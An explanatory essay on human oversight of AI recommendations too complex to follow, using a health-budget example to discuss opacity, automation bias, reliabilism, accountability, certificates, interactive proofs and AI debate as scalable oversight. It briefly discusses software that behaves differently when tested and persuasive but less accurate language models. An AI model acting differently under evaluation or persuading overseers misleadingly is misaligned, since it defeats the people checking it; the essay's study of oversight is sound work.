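# Human oversight of AI recommendations that people cannot fully follow

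## What it means to oversee a recommendation one cannot follow

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an automated system and has the authority to change what it does. In the best-known arrangement, called human in the loop, a person must approve, change or reject each recommendation before it takes effect. Doctors work this way with programs that read scans, and some bank staff with programs that score loan applications. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. All of this depends on the person being able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but AI systems increasingly use more variables and more mathematics than that person can check.

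A hypothetical official in a regional health authority must approve a plan that divides €2 billion among 400 programmes, from dialysis to school nursing. An AI system drew up the plan in two stages. First, a statistical model trained on past records estimated how much health each programme would produce at each level of funding. An optimisation program then searched for the split with the highest estimated total that met all 6,000 constraints: staffing minimums, signed contracts, legal entitlements, and limits on how much any district may lose in one year. The official has three working days to review a table of 400 amounts and a two-page summary, and she cannot redo the calculation.

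### Sources of opacity

A recommendation is opaque when a person cannot follow how it came about. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the way machine-learning systems work at the scale at which they are useful. Lack of time is another cause. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog written by academics, describes opacity as the inability to survey the steps of a process "in a timely manner". By that definition, opacity depends partly on how much time and effort checking takes and how valuable the output is.

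The right remedy depends on the source of the opacity. If the vendor keeps the optimiser's objective confidential, publishing it solves that problem. Secrecy is the only source of opacity that disclosure alone can remove. If the official has the code but no training in optimisation, disclosure helps only once she learns to read the code or hires someone who can.

Suppose she can read it. Checking one constraint against the plan by hand takes perhaps a minute, so checking 6,000 would take 100 hours, and she has 24. Giving her more documents would add to the work. She needs more days, more colleagues or fewer decisions. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch makes the same point with an employee who can genuinely review 10 AI decisions a day but not 10,000.

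The size of a computation is a separate obstacle. If the optimiser performed a billion arithmetic operations, the official would need about 139 years to repeat them at one per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Full disclosure, more expertise and a longer deadline would not make this feasible.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave this difference its standard formulation in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if she could not know them all, given the kind of creature she is. Secrecy, missing training and a short deadline make the budget plan opaque to this official this week, while the billion operations make it essentially opaque to any human being.

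Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, presses the objection that it is unclear which elements are relevant. The official can look at every element if the computation is described as 400 amounts, but if it is described as single additions, it is doubtful that she needs to know each one. Beisbart discusses a revised definition, on which a computation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. He accepts that most simulations are opaque in this sense but finds the definition too narrow. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This separates two problems for the official, who can neither confirm that the plan is correct nor see why diabetes screening lost a third of its money. A second computer might settle whether the plan is correct without helping her understand the cut to screening.

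The statistical model in the first stage adds a difficulty that has little to do with her arithmetic. Humphreys also counted a process as opaque when no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*. A trained model can be like this in practice, because its developers can publish every number inside it and still be unable to state a rule for why school nursing scored low. Alvarado (2021) goes further in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, arguing that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the person's limitations at all.

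None of this is unique to AI. Crooked Timber points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys' sense. The official has presumably approved epidemiologists' forecasts that she could not have produced.

### What the human is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including correcting the system, justifying its decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and serving as a "warm body". In the budget example, people mostly hope the official will catch errors, impose values and carry responsibility. She can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

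Suppose a clerk entered one hospital's dialysis patients twice. The official, who knows the region, catches the error when she sees that the hospital's dialysis funding has doubled, and she sends the plan back. The plan also cuts hospice funding by a quarter, because the designers set the optimiser to maximise years of life gained and gave no weight to pain relief. This cut results from the designers' values rather than a malfunction, and the official approves those values when she signs the plan.

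A colleague in the same post might do the reverse. He reads the objective, insists that it give weight to palliative care and cap rural cuts more tightly, and has the system run again. The new plan reflects the authority's priorities, but it still allocates money for dialysis patients who do not exist.

Either of them can answer for the plan before the regional council without having improved it. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described this danger on the institute's podcast. He used Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the human takes the blame and shields the technology, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. His example was the two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against "scapegoating"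 people for human-in-the-loop failures that were often outside their control. A person can also improve the plan without answering for it. A junior analyst who finds the duplicated patients but never signs anything has caught the error and carries no public responsibility for the plan.

Opacity makes some of these jobs harder than others. The official has almost no chance of catching errors in the optimiser's arithmetic. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) repeats earlier critics' observation that asking for such checks is ironic, because organisations often bring in these systems to do better than human experts and then appoint those same experts to supervise them. Opacity interferes less with imposing values, because somebody has to choose the optimiser's objective. The official can debate whether pain relief should count without following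 any of the search, though she may still fail to foresee what her chosen weights will do to 400 programmes.

### In, on and over the loop

The official who must sign before any money moves is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the system shifted money between programmes every week on its own while she watched a dashboard and could halt a transfer. She would be over the loop if she set the objective and the spending limits, decided whether the authority should use the system, and reviewed its record once a year.

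Usage varies, especially for "over the loop". The DPEX Network's *Part I* of a series on human oversight, from a training network for data-protection staff, treats "over the loop" as governance of the whole system and "on the loop" as monitoring with the power to step in. The Model AI Governance Framework (2020), from Singapore's data-protection regulator, the PDPC, partly covers how to choose the level of human involvement. Computer Weekly reported that when DBS Bank aligned its anti-money-laundering model with that framework, it chose a "human-over-the-loop" approach that let the model sort transactions itself. That sounds closer to what others call "on the loop". Readers therefore learn little from being told that a system has a human over the loop unless they also know what that person may do and when.

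The overseer's position affects how much opacity matters. Over the loop, the official never needs to follow one plan's calculation, but she will also not notice this year's duplicated patients. In the loop, she sees the plan in time to stop it, but her single signature covers 400 allocations, and three days allow only 3.6 minutes for each. Laux expects the next generation of systems to move people further from individual decisions, because when an AI agent acts on its own recommendations, the organisation can often place a person only on the loop.

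### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person needs more than the right position to oversee effectively. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The official has it if her refusal stops the payments. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In the budget case, a pseudo-option would be a refusal form that the finance department ignores, paying out according to the plan whatever she writes. An unattractive option still counts. If refusal means that clinics open the financial year without money, she has the power but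 will rarely want to use it. Small corrections are difficult because raising one programme's amount takes money from others and may break constraints elsewhere. Unless she can have the optimiser run again with her change, she has little choice but to accept or reject the whole plan.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and about what would reduce it. Opacity mainly affects this condition. Sterz and colleagues allow a person to be ignorant of some aspects of the situation as long as she knows enough to achieve her aims. The official doesn't need to follow the billion operations, but she does need to know what the objective counts, where the patient numbers came from, which programmes changed most since last year, and what an override would do. If the duplicated patients are in a data file that nobody shows her, she lacks the one fact that matters, however clear the summary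 is.

Self-control means she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues note that exhaustion can undermine it, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Checking line 290 of a 400-line table would test her self-control. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The four small design workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so they are evidence only about how the work feels.

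The overseer must also want to reduce the risk, and her motives must fit her role. An official whose own performance review depends on passing the budget by 31 March has a reason not to examine it too closely. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. They also suggest that accountability can weaken oversight, because people may approve outputs they would otherwise have changed if only overrides require a written report.

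On this account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible. An official who signed but could not have known about the duplicated patients may therefore be answerable to the council without being morally responsible for the mistake. The account is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge vague because different settings need different amounts. The definition does not specify how much knowledge is sufficient when nobody can follow the calculation.

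### Measuring the person and the system

"Human-in-the-loop evaluation" has two senses. In the first, people grade what an AI system produces. Ten officials might compare two draft budgets and say which is better, and developers can use their verdicts to rank or train systems. In the second, a test measures how well the person and the system perform together, for example by giving an official plans with known mistakes and counting how many she sends back. High marks from graders show that they liked what they could see. If they cannot follow the calculation, they may give high marks because the summary is clear. The second kind of test is needed to find out whether the official would stop a bad plan. Laux makes a similar point about training: an organisation can meet a formal requirement by instructing its overseers, but it has to test them afterwards to learn whether the instructions work.

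A small invented trial can illustrate the vocabulary of joint tests. Two officials each review 100 yes-or-no funding recommendations for which the organisers know the right answer. The system is right on 80, and each official working alone is right on 70. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a right decision.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
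| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Right decisions with the system, out of 100 | 76 | 85 |

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Official A meets this standard, with 76 right decisions using the system against 70 without it. Synergy means that the pair does better than either would alone. Official A falls short of synergy because the system alone would have made 80 right decisions, while Official B reaches it with 85. A report that AI improved A's decisions would be true, but the authority would have got more decisions right that day by using the system without A.

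An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Overreliance is accepting wrong recommendations. A accepted 14 of the 20 wrong ones, or 70 per cent. Under-reliance is rejecting right recommendations. A rejected 10 of the 80 right ones, or 12.5 per cent. Reducing one can increase the other. An official who approves everything never rejects a right recommendation but accepts every wrong one, and so gets the same score as the system.

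Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Measuring it requires comparing how well people spot problems with and without a recommendation. Suppose 50 files each contain a visible sign of trouble, such as a patient count that doubled overnight. If officials spot the trouble in 40 files without a recommendation but in only 25 with a recommendation to approve, the drop of 15 measures the bias. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with systems that usually work well, since it is then rational to attend to something else.

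Overreliance can also occur without bias. If a recommendation is wrong but the file contains no sign of the error, an official who accepts it is mistaken even though she weighed the evidence properly. Opacity makes such cases more common, and telling officials to be more vigilant does not prevent them.

All of these rates except agreement can be measured only when the right answer is known. In a real budget, nobody knows the best split of €2 billion, and next year's health figures will reflect much besides the plan. Organisers can plant mistakes, such as the duplicated patients, and count how often officials find them, but this tests only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

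## Arguments over whether a decision requires understanding

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much an overseer has to know when she cannot follow a calculation. One argument implies that she would have to be able to do the whole analysis herself, in which case there was little point in buying the system. This argument, the verification dilemma, runs as follows:

1. A reviewer can tell whether an analysis is right only if she already knows the right analysis or can work it out herself.
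2. If she can, the system is redundant.
3. If she cannot, her approval protects nobody from the system's errors.
4. Human review therefore either makes the system redundant or fails as a safeguard.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that it is "incoherent" to expect general-purpose AI to save labour while human review of its output acts as a safeguard. General-purpose AI here means systems built on large language models that will attempt any task a user can describe. They think human review can work for narrow tools, such as one that gives an officer a risk score with a known error rate. She combines the score with what she knows about the case and isn't asked to check how the tool works. But a language model that writes an intelligence assessment does the officer's own analytical work, so she can find an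 error in it only by knowing or deriving the correct assessment.

### Does checking cost as much as producing?

The official in the budget example found the duplicated dialysis patients without knowing how much money dialysis should have received. She needed far less knowledge to find one fault than she would have needed to confirm that the plan had none. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on this difference, OSVerify, which proposes a particular error in a solution and then tests repeatedly whether the error is real. It found errors in published research papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them. A search that finds no error is weaker evidence, because it may have missed one.

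The dilemma assumes that checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, which is only sometimes true. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's logic. But the work also depends on what information comes with the answer. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, estimated how much of a tool's output people had to review to keep errors within a set tolerance. They had to review all of it when the tool gave no indication of its confidence, and 49 per cent when it had to cite sources and state its confidence. Errors stayed within the tolerance on new data in 17 of 20 configurations.

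For some problems the gap is much larger, because the answer can come with a certificate, extra information that makes it far easier to check than to find. The next section gives the proofs. In the budget case, a short program could test the finished plan against all 6,000 constraints in seconds, but the test would not rule out a better plan.

Spot checks also save work. Suppose 20 of the 400 estimates of health gained rest on faulty patient records, and the official's staff rework 50 randomly chosen estimates from the original files. This takes an eighth of the work of a full check, and they will miss all 20 faulty estimates only about 6 per cent of the time. If only one estimate is faulty, however, they will miss it 87.5 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore useful for learning whether a process is generally sound, but it is a poor way to catch a single serious mistake.

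The official could also give the checking to a second AI system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that somebody must then verify the second system's work, because a person remains accountable, and that this chain of checks ends with a human reviewer who has limited time. Better accuracy may not reduce the number of errors she has to catch. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. This objection depends, though, on a person having to check the last system directly, and she might instead accept that system because it has a good record.

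### Accepting a result because the process is reliable

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot retrace that process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this view to computer simulations. They accept that most simulations have more steps than anyone can survey, but argue that scientists need not distrust the results for that reason. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

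Durán and Formanek still expect a researcher to have reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- Verification establishes that the program solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis compares models built in different ways.
- The history of a technique includes its failures as well as its successes.
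- Experts judge the assumptions and the range of plausible results.

Their example of robustness compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing areas linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second showed 5 to 10 per cent more of the population infected. That agreement is a reason to believe the timing, even for someone who could follow neither computation.

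Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. An explanation can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Patients would have done better if surgeons had trusted the theory less and asked for a trial sooner.

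A reliabilist would tell the budget official to ask whether the health gains predicted for earlier budgets appeared, whether a second team's model produces a similar plan, and whether the system's plans have turned out better than her colleagues'. On this view, she does not need to worry about the billion operations.

### When the record is a poor guide

A good record helps only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Durán and Formanek themselves warn against carrying a method that worked in one field into a completely different one. Conditions can also change within a field. If a new drug halves the number of people who need dialysis, a model trained on older records will overestimate what dialysis money achieves. Developers may also update the system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with such a system about a treatment. Reliabilism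 seems to imply that she should go with whichever of them is more reliable, but the paper concludes that reliabilism does not yet settle the matter. She would need to know how reliable she and the current version of the system each are on patients like this one.

One reply is that reliability means more than past success. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines it as a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, and compares the algorithm to a microscope, which people trust partly because they know how to use it and how it works. This definition is better but makes reliability harder to establish, most of all for general-purpose AI. Relins and Birks argue that open-ended writing often has no agreed standard of success, so good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on the next.

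Rare decisions leave too little evidence to show that a system is reliable. The authority adopts only one budget a year, and a system with a 26 per cent chance of producing a bad budget each year would still get through ten years without one about 5 per cent of the time. Ten good years therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about a quarter at the usual 95 per cent standard. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the authority would need about 3,000 budgets without a failure. Durán and Formanek concede that in climate science, where data are scarce, the justification comes largely from expert knowledge, which they call a rather weak source of reliability when taken alone. Reliabilism therefore has to rely on one of its weaker sources of justification when decisions are rare and serious.

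Unlike a drug in a trial, software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. The results were accurate, but regulators could learn little from them about the cars' emissions on the road. A reliabilist can rightly answer that the regulators measured the wrong process and should have measured cars in ordinary use. But then a record from tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave in use until someone has shown that it behaves the same way in both settings. Where a failure would be catastrophic, people cannot wait for a record from ordinary use to build up.

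### Dependence on human experts

Officials already rely on people whose work they cannot check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) treats such reliance as the normal condition of knowledge. As *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) recounts, Hardwig observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence of his own, and that he had neither the time nor the intellect to collect it all. *Authority* (Willard, 1990) similarly argues that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, and that demanding each of them master every complex field is unsatisfactory. If dependence alone made a decision illegitimate, almost no public decision would be legitimate, with or without AI.

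This part of the argument carries over to machines, but some of the reasons for trusting experts do not. An epidemiologist who advises the authority may live in the region and use its hospitals. She can lose her job or reputation over bad advice, and the council can call her in and question her. An optimiser has nothing to lose, but its vendor does, so a contract with penalties can replace some of the missing incentive. However, the vendor's interest in keeping the contract may differ from the patients' interest in good care.

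Her arguments are also evidence, because bad reasoning in front of the council gives its members some reason to doubt her conclusion. Relins and Birks think that judging a conclusion by its arguments doesn't work with language models, whose fluent justifications may not reflect what produced the answer. They cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

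Rivals can also challenge experts. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) cites ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, as outsiders who challenged credentialed experts in a highly technical field, but adds that such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and hard work. An authority can commission a rival model, but that model needs to be independent of the first. If two advisers are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same question one time in 100. If both learned from the same faulty patient records, they may be wrong together nearly one time in ten, and their agreement will falsely reassure the authority.

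### Reasons owed to the people affected

People who live under a plan may have a complaint even if the plan is good and the official can reasonably believe that it is. John Danaher's 2016 paper *The Threat of Algocracy* argues that opaque algorithms threaten the legitimacy of "algocracy", meaning public decision-making that relies on algorithms. He modelled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. On this view, people subject to a decision are owed a process they can take part in and reasons they can assess. A hospice patient whose service loses a quarter of its funding is owed such reasons even if the region as a whole gains years of life. Danaher doubted that either resisting these systems or adapting people to them would solve the problem without sacrificing other things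 of value.

The reliabilist can answer that the reasons given may concern the decision procedure. The authority can tell the patient what the system was built to maximise, who chose that aim, how well earlier plans did, and where to appeal. It would say much the same about a plan drawn up by epidemiologists. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, take up this question for patients, managers and regulators. They treat past synergy between a person and an AI system as one piece of evidence that others can reasonably accept the pair's predictions. They acknowledge that such success can be seen only after the fact, and that current measures do not show whether it will continue if the data change.

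This answer works reasonably well for the plan's arithmetic but not for its aim. The patient has little use for an account of the optimiser's search, and a good record is a fair reason to believe that the plan does maximise years of life. But her complaint is that years of life are the wrong thing to maximise for people who are dying, and a record of successful budgets cannot answer that. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji asks whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Even a superb review by an official would fail that test if it left the hospice patient with no way to object.

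### Who answers for the decision

Even a perfect check of the plan would not settle who is responsible for it. In response to the idea that AI systems could verify themselves, *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes fields also need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. The danger is that an organisation will appoint someone who can accept responsibility but cannot understand the content. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation.

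A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in March 2018, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for the last six seconds and so bore some blame. But the company had ignored safety flaws in its technology, and the employee alone faced criminal liability.

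In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to say what makes human control over such systems meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and their account builds on philosophical work about free will. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, describes the account's two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does.

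Neither condition requires anyone to follow the steps. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals, and much less on whether someone is operating it from moment to moment. The budget system fails the tracking condition because pain relief is a relevant reason, yet no fact about it could change the plan. If the designers added pain relief to the objective, the plan would track that reason even though the official still could not retrace the search. The authority would also need someone, in the design team or in the office, who understood how the new objective affects patients and accepted responsibility for it.

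Giving people more influence over a decision may make it harder to assign responsibility for the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* sorts arrangements by what the person can change. In trivial monitoring, an official can only sign or refuse the system's plan. In an endpoint action, she picks one of several finished plans. In an involved interaction, she and the system go back and forth with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer she gives changes what the system computes next. The paper models the person as an oracle, an outside source that a computing machine can consult. A machine that can consult its oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one limited to a single question, but its course is harder to predict. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are more than a million possible sequences of answers. The paper concludes that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the more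 the official shapes the plan, the harder it becomes to explain which parts of the outcome are due to her.

The trade-off is plausible, but calling it "unavoidable" overstates it, because the paper equates predicting what a process will do with explaining what it did. Although a million sequences were possible beforehand, the authority can log the one that took place. If the software gives the same output for the same inputs, an investigator can change one of the official's answers, run the process again and see what difference it made. The paper argues that even with logs it may be impossible to separate the official's contribution from the system's, since each of the system's questions also influenced how she answered the next. This is a real difficulty, but it also arises with committees and their advisers.

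### Ends and means

A popular compromise is that people should set the goals and machines should work out how to reach them. This idea has some merit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides human effort into specifying what is wanted and checking the result. If a task has size *E* and a share *ν* of it requires new decisions, specification takes *ν* × *E* effort. This effort remains even when checking takes none, because someone who can tell whether an output is correct must still decide what to ask for.

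But people rarely settle on their ends before they see the means. Suppose that €1 million spent on dialysis yields 20 years of life, while the same sum spent on hospices yields two years of life and 30 patient-years of pain relief. If a year of pain relief counts for *w* years of life, hospices score higher when 2 + 30*w* > 20, or *w* > 0.6. An official therefore chooses dialysis by entering 0.5 and hospices by entering 0.7. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion on which number is right until they see how each would affect the wards. A later section covers methods for choosing such weights.

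Values also enter through proxies, the measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. Ji gives the example of need becoming "a predicted cost". Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people who need dialysis. The first has a clinic and treated 900 of them last year, while the second has no clinic and treated 500. A model that measures need by past treatment will put the second district's need at 56 per cent of the first's, and the plan will send it less money even though more people there went untreated. The analyst who picked that measure probably saw it as a technical choice, as with the limit on how much any district may lose in a year. That limit protects people from sudden cuts, but it also preserves whatever unfairness was in last year's budget.

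Reviewers find it hardest to notice options that nobody gave the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* compares a route planner that offers several ways to drive with one that starts from "I want to visit my sibling" and can suggest taking the train or going another day. The budget system can close the gap between the two dialysis districts only by moving money among 400 existing programmes, so it will never propose a mobile clinic, and the official will not find one in her table.

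## What a weaker checker can verify: certificates, interactive proofs and debate

The budget system only divides money among its 400 programmes, so it will never propose something outside them, such as a mobile clinic. But it may be able to prove that no other split among those programmes scores higher. Many optimisation problems allow such a proof, called a certificate, which the official could check without repeating the search.

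### A certificate for the best plan

Suppose an authority has €4 million to spend on dialysis and school nursing. In its model, each million spent on dialysis produces 3 units of health and each million spent on nursing produces 2. The dialysis clinics can use at most €3 million. If *x* and *y* are the millions spent on dialysis and nursing, the task is to maximise 3*x* + 2*y* subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 3 and *x*, *y* ≥ 0.

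The machine recommends *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, which is worth 11. The official can see that this plan respects the limits. To learn whether a better one exists, she doubles the budget constraint and adds the dialysis limit:

2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, or 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is now the health score, so no permitted plan can score above 11. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. She doesn't need to know how the machine found the plan or the multipliers.

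The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a best plan exists and the objective and constraints are linear, as they are here. With 6,000 constraints, the certificate is a list of about 6,000 multipliers, which is too long to check by hand, but a short program that somebody else wrote can check it easily. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether to open a clinic, complicate this. The multipliers may then show only that no plan can score above, say, 11.4 when the recommended plan scores 11, but the official would still know that she was giving up at most 0.4.

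The proof shows that the plan is the best one within the stated model, but not that the model is accurate. If €1 million spent on dialysis actually yields 1 unit of health instead of 3, the best plan is to spend all €4 million on nursing, which yields 8 units, while the recommended plan yields 5. Every line of the certificate would still be correct, because it only covers reasoning within the model. For the same reason, a certificate would not reveal duplicated dialysis patients or a missing weight for pain relief, which are errors in the model itself.

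### Random tests

A certificate like this leaves no doubt about the arithmetic. Other checks save work by accepting a small, known risk of error. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published one for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a machine outputs *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying *A* by *B* directly takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about three million. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a column *t* of zeros and ones, computes *Bt*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the answer with *Ct*. If *C* is right, the two columns always match.

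In a two-by-two example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine reports a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With the column *t* = (0, 1), *Bt* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Bt*) is (22, 50), while *Ct* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. The column (1, 1) also exposes it, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a short proof that the test exposes any wrong product at least half the time. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry in some row *j* and column *k*. Fix every coin toss except the *k*th. Entry *j* of *Dt* is then a fixed number if the *k*th toss gives 0, and that number plus the nonzero entry if it gives 1. These two values differ, so at least one is nonzero and exposes the error. Ten independent rounds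 therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. This holds wherever the error is, as long as the machine committed to *C* before the coin tosses.

Random spot checks are much weaker than Freivalds tests. If one item in 1,000 is faulty and an inspector makes 1,000 random draws with replacement, the fault goes undetected with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A spot check finds a fault only if it draws the faulty item, whereas one wrong entry in a matrix makes at least half of all possible Freivalds tests fail.

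### Soundness and completeness

Completeness and soundness describe how good a check is. A check is complete if an honest prover with a true claim can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. It is sound if any prover, however able or dishonest, has only a low probability of getting a false claim accepted. Ten rounds of Freivalds' test have perfect completeness and a soundness error of at most 1 in 1,024. If an official signs every plan, the check has perfect completeness but no soundness. The reverse is true if the official refuses every plan.

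In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks the prover questions, often chosen at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in the class PSPACE this way. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The PCP theorem, also from the 1990s, shows how to rewrite the solution to a large class of problems so that a verifier can meaningfully check it by reading just three random bits.

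Both theorems need an exact mathematical definition of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorems fail once the computation may consult a black box, which answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. A person judging whether a contract clause is fair is a black box in this sense. To verify claims that depend on human judgement, researchers working on scalable oversight added a second prover.

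### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most useful true information. Developers would train both systems to win, and a win for one is a loss for the other.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows a long argument. Suppose one system, the claimant, reports that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them herself. The claimant must also report how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the two figures must add up to 78,499. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too. A second system, the challenger, identifies a half with a wrong figure. The claimant then splits that half in the same way, and after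 about 20 rounds the two systems disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, so she settles a claim about a million numbers with some addition and one primality test.

Longer exchanges allow the same judge to settle harder questions. On her own she can answer only those in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one system proposes a solution for her to check, she can answer those in the larger class NP. A reply from a second system lets her answer harder questions still. If the number of turns can be polynomial, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both systems play optimally. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge can consult a black box.

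"Optimal play" is a strong assumption. The proof assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never misjudges a step, rather than a person. In the example of counting primes, the challenger must know which half of the count is wrong, and with the best method available in 2018, the work this takes grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". Their case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they said experiments would have to test in each setting. A later section covers debates before human judges and debate as a training method.

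### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly efficient debate so that an honest system could win without unlimited computing power. The claimant writes out its reasoning step by step, the challenger points to a step that does not follow, and the judge examines only that step. An honest system needs only polynomially many steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the reasoning gets longer, so if an AI system drafted a contract, human raters would read the same number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

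A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets it out in detail. The judge resolves a dispute by averaging 192*d*² log 100 answers to the same question, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the result is to small errors. If that measure is 1, she needs about 20 million answers. Such proofs are rarely written to find the smallest possible number, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

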